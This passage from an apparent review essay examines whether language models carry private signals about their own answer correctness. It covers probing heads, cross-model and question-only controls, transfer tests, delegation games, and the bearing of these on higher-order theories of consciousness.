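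A much simpler predictor slightly outperformed the hidden-state network in two tests on new domains. Seo and colleagues told the model to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its top candidates for the first token. They used the labels only to choose how many candidates to average and where to set the threshold. This predictor scored 0.76 on the restricted Mintaka questions and 0.73 on ParaRel's new domains. It did worse on Explain, where one word can't stand in for a long answer.

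Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a much richer description of the question as their baseline: a list of 3,072 numbers from a commercial OpenAI text encoder. They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, recording each model's activity at the last token of a trivia question, before it had written anything. Their head is about as simple as a head can be. Let *μ*₁ be the average activity for questions the model went on to answer correctly and *μ*₀ the average for those it got wrong. A new question with activity *h* gets the score

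(*h* − *μ*) · (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) / ‖*μ*₁ − *μ*₀‖

where *μ* is the midpoint between the two averages. The score is the question's position along a line from "wrong" to "right". The researchers fitted both predictors to questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia collection, and applied them unchanged to other sets. The table gives the average AUROC across the six models.

| Test questions | Question only | Model's activity |
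|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The question-only predictor outperformed the head on fresh TriviaQA questions for five of the six models, but the head did better in 17 of 18 comparisons on the three new factual sets. This is some of the best evidence that a head can learn more than the surface features of a question, because its advantage appears where patterns specific to trivia questions no longer help. The models' stated confidence mostly didn't reflect this information. When Cencerrado and colleagues asked for a confidence percentage, the percentages predicted success on TriviaQA with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.64.

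The uncertainty head may have learned to detect fame. Among one Mistral model's correct answers to the birth-year questions, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest, and those about a British actor and an American film-maker scored lowest. A well-read person could produce a similar ranking without knowing anything about Mistral. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that, on a separate set of questions designed to test the effect of difficulty, question features predicted errors about as well as hidden states did.

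### Reading a different model

Another language model also registers how famous Darwin is, which makes it a better control than a text encoder. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, had Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. They fine-tuned whole models for this instead of training small heads. In one version, the predicting model saw only the question, and in the other, it also saw the answer it had to judge. The AUROC scores were:

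| Predictor | Qwen's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, question only | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama, question only | 0.732 | 0.747 |
| Qwen, with the answer | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama, with the answer | 0.784 | 0.788 |

Qwen may be the better predictor in general, and one model's errors may be easier to predict than the other's. Both effects cancel if we add the two self-predictions, subtract the two cross-predictions and halve the result:

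(0.763 + 0.747 − 0.732 − 0.753) / 2 ≈ 0.01

The average advantage of predicting oneself is therefore about 0.01 from the question alone and about −0.02 with the answer visible. Qwen answers more questions correctly, so it can judge Llama's answers, whereas a model judging its own answer tends to repeat the mistake that produced it.

Xiao and colleagues emphasize accuracy, which was 78.2% for Qwen and 77.6% for Llama when predicting Llama's success. Accuracy is a poor measure here because Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so a program that always predicted "right" would have done as well as either model.

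They also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models at once. It was better at predicting its own successes than a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's record, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835. They conclude that models learn to predict correctness from records of past performance rather than through introspection. The combined record was about eight times as large, which may explain part of the improvement. Because fine-tuning changes the whole model, these results also provide little evidence about what a head could learn from the original model's hidden states.

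In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) gave questions from three factual and two mathematical datasets to Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and recorded each model's hidden states at the end of the question. For each model, they trained linear heads to predict whether its answers were correct, some from its own states and others from the states of the other two models. On the full test sets, heads that read the model's own states had little or no advantage. Heads that read Gemma's states were often the best outside predictors for both of the other models.

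Any two of the three models are both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A head that reads Gemma's states can therefore predict Llama's failures by detecting Gemma's own. To remove the effect of this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues scored the same trained heads only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On the factual questions, own-state heads now outperformed the others in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by about 5%. On the mathematical questions, they still had no advantage.

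The factual result is good evidence for a private signal, but the 5% advantage makes the signal look more useful than it is. Suppose Llama knows a fact and Gemma does not. If Gemma's activity reflects its own failure to recall the fact, a head reading Gemma will predict that Llama fails too, which is wrong for every such question in the restricted test. That head therefore does worse than it would if Gemma had no private signal. The 5% combines the help a head gets from its own model's signal with the harm it gets from the other model's. Either effect requires at least one model to have a private signal, so the researchers' main conclusion still holds. In ordinary use, where the models usually agree, the advantage is small.

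The difference between facts and mathematics makes sense if the signal comes from memory retrieval. Whether a model has memorized a fact depends on its particular training, while the difficulty of a math problem may depend more on the problem itself. The factual advantage emerged from the early-to-middle layers onward, which would also fit memory retrieval.

*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) reports a similar test of whether heads could predict the part of a model's accuracy that was particular to that model. It used three models that answer questions about images. The heads could not predict this part across 31 kinds of tasks. Across different image conditions, they could predict it only for GLM-4.6V-Flash, with a partial correlation of 0.44 from its own states and 0.35 and 0.33 from those of the other two models. The paper concludes that the information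 is not particular to the model's own states. However, the estimated advantage of using the model's own states is 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.28, so the data are also compatible with a substantial advantage.

### Moving a trained head to a new task

The equivalent of an animal transfer test is to freeze a head after training and test it on a new kind of question without giving it new labels.

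In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested four Mistral and Llama models on ten datasets, ranging from trivia to movie reviews. They found that a head works best when it reads the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital. For one Mistral model on TriviaQA, reading these tokens gave an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.76 at the end of the question. But the heads transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks, they did no better than scores computed from token probabilities. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models contain several skill-specific signals of truthfulness rather than a universal one.

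Later results have been mixed. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained heads for several Qwen3 models on two question sets and tested them on a third. Both the new design and an ordinary linear head performed poorly, and only the test on TriviaQA gave a clearly meaningful result. This may be because the three sets differed in answer format and kind of error. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) had more success with a detector that uses changes in a model's hidden states under perturbation. After training on TriviaQA, the frozen detector scored 0.85 for Mistral and 0.71 to 0.73 for Qwen on DROP, a reading-comprehension test. That is a larger jump than Orgad and colleagues' results would suggest.

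Transfer by itself doesn't show that a head reads the model's own state. Xiao and colleagues trained a predictor for many models on MMLU, and it ranked answers on TriviaQA as well as one trained on TriviaQA (0.896 against 0.895). It recognized bad answers using general knowledge, from the questions and written answers, without access to the activity of the models that wrote them. Its probabilities transferred less well. They were off by 0.105 on average, against 0.023 for the predictor trained on TriviaQA, until the researchers recalibrated them with 5% of the new data.

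Cencerrado and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence because it also tested the question-only predictor on the same transfer, and that predictor did worse. However, the experiment did not include a comparison with a head reading another model.

### Giving the model itself an opt-out

Orgad and colleagues also found cases in which a model's hidden states favored the right answer while the model repeatedly gave a wrong one. An experimenter has to let the model decide in order to find out whether it acts on its own uncertainty.

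*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts the opt-out task from animal research. In its Delegate Game, a model can answer each question or pass it to a teammate, and the goal is for the team to get as many right as possible. The prompt includes an invented earlier round that shows how good the teammate is. Ackerman tested models released between February 2024 and August 2025 on two sets of questions, one on graduate-level science and one on obscure facts, each in both multiple-choice and short-answer form.

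Ackerman compared each decision with the model's result on the same question in an earlier test. He controlled statistically for topic, answer type, question length and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. For models whose token probabilities are available, he also controlled for the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

Many models still delegated more on questions they had answered incorrectly, and this tendency was generally stronger in newer models. The effect was weak, with a partial correlation of at most 0.3. Delegation correlated more strongly with the spread of the model's earlier token probabilities, at up to nearly 0.5. It therefore followed the model's indecision more closely than its errors, as the 2006 macaque's opt-outs did.

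The models also misused public cues. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than either member would have been alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set and 8.6 on another.

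Models could still succeed in a variant of the game where they produced only the decision to answer or delegate, which makes response competition a less likely explanation. Cues that Ackerman didn't measure could still explain some of the effect, and he acknowledges that developers may have trained some models to identify questions they are bad at. Another model's token probabilities on the same questions would be a useful further control. If those probabilities predicted the delegations equally well, the general difficulty of the questions would be enough to explain the delegations.

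Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question it has answered before and is told that its answer was wrong, but isn't shown that answer. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have said and choose something else. After Ackerman subtracted the changes that occurred when the prompt said only that the response had been "lost in transmission", the best models changed their answers about half as often as perfect self-prediction would require. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 were the only models whose success on both multiple-choice sets he couldn't attribute to guessing, picking implausible options or answering more randomly.

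*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Princeton, reports stronger results. The researchers first measured each model's confidence without letting it abstain, then gave it that option. The models abstained as if they applied a threshold to their confidence, and confidence had about ten times the effect of the alternatives tested. The confidence that models stated in words also independently predicted abstention, though it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did. This is hard to explain if models abstain only because every answer is weak, since stated confidence should then add nothing. The result doesn't show where the stated confidence comes from, because a model could also base it on how difficult the question looks.

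### An experiment that combines the tests

Each test leaves open an explanation that another can rule out, so it makes sense to run them together. To test Llama-3.1-8B, for example, an experimenter could select trivia questions that most other models answer correctly and train three predictors of Llama's errors on the same labels: a head that takes Llama's activity as input, a head that takes Gemma's, and a predictor given only the question. The experimenter would then freeze all three and test them on harder questions, which other models get right about half the time, from another factual domain such as Olympic medals. This keeps difficulty nearly constant across the test questions, and using factual questions again prevents the predictors from failing only because the skill has changed.

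The easy questions must still produce some errors. With an error rate of 10%, 10,000 questions would give 1,000 wrong answers, which should be enough, since Cencerrado and colleagues needed only about 2,560 questions to match their full training set. If the questions were very easy, a larger share of the answers marked wrong would actually be right. For example, if the answer key rejects 2% of right answers, that share is about 28% when Llama's true error rate is 5%, and about 10% when it is 15%.

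A test with 2,000 hard questions would be large enough. If Llama gets half of them wrong, an AUROC near 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.012. A difference of 0.05 between two predictors is then about three times its own standard error, even if their scores vary independently.

| Result on the hard questions | What it would show |
|---|---|
| All three near 0.5 | What the predictors learned on easy questions does not apply to hard ones. Llama could still have a different signal there. |
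| Question-only predictor matches the Llama head, both above 0.5 | Visible features of the question are enough to explain the head's success. |
| Gemma head matches the Llama head, and both beat the question-only predictor | The head uses information that other capable models also have, such as how well known a fact is. |
| Gemma head beats the Llama head | Gemma represents the questions better, which could hide a private signal in Llama. |
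| Llama head beats both | Llama's activity contains information about its own success that these onlookers lack, and the head can learn it from easy questions. |

Heads trained on Gemma may be better at predicting either model's errors, so the experimenter should also train heads on both models to predict Gemma's errors, then calculate the average self-prediction advantage, as with Qwen and Llama.

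The training schedule is the same as the one the macaque had in his new density ranges. Critics of the macaque experiment had to construct a cue learner afterward to fit his opt-outs, but here the cue learner is the question-only predictor. It gets the same training as the head, and its predictions are fixed before the test begins.

If the Llama head did better, that would mean Llama's activity provides a private cue in Hampton's sense, but it wouldn't show that Llama uses the cue. To test whether it does, the experimenter could let Llama skip the hard questions and see whether it skips those where the head predicts an error. She could then shift Llama's activity toward the "wrong" end of the head's scale. If Llama skipped more often, and comparable shifts in other directions didn't have this effect, the signal would help determine when Llama skips a question.

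### Higher-order theories of consciousness

Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in that state. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), Butlin, Long and colleagues drew up a list of 14 indicators in 2023 from these and other theories, and concluded that no AI system at the time was conscious but that there was no obvious barrier to building one that met the indicators. *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes a higher-order indicator on the list: the system must act on beliefs that it tends to revise in response to its own metacognitive monitoring. A model would have some of what such monitoring needs if its activity carried private information about its own success and it used that information to decide when to answer. The tests are therefore relevant to the indicator, but passing them would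 not prove that a model meets it. An uncertainty head sits outside the model, so the model does not necessarily represent what the head represents. Even a model that acts on the signal might be like Carruthers and Williams' monkey, which is affected by its indecision without representing it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that privileged access is not enough to establish introspection in the strong sense. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) finds supportive evidence for this indicator but states that it does not evaluate consciousness. The indicator also matters only to the extent that some higher-order theory is true, which researchers still dispute.
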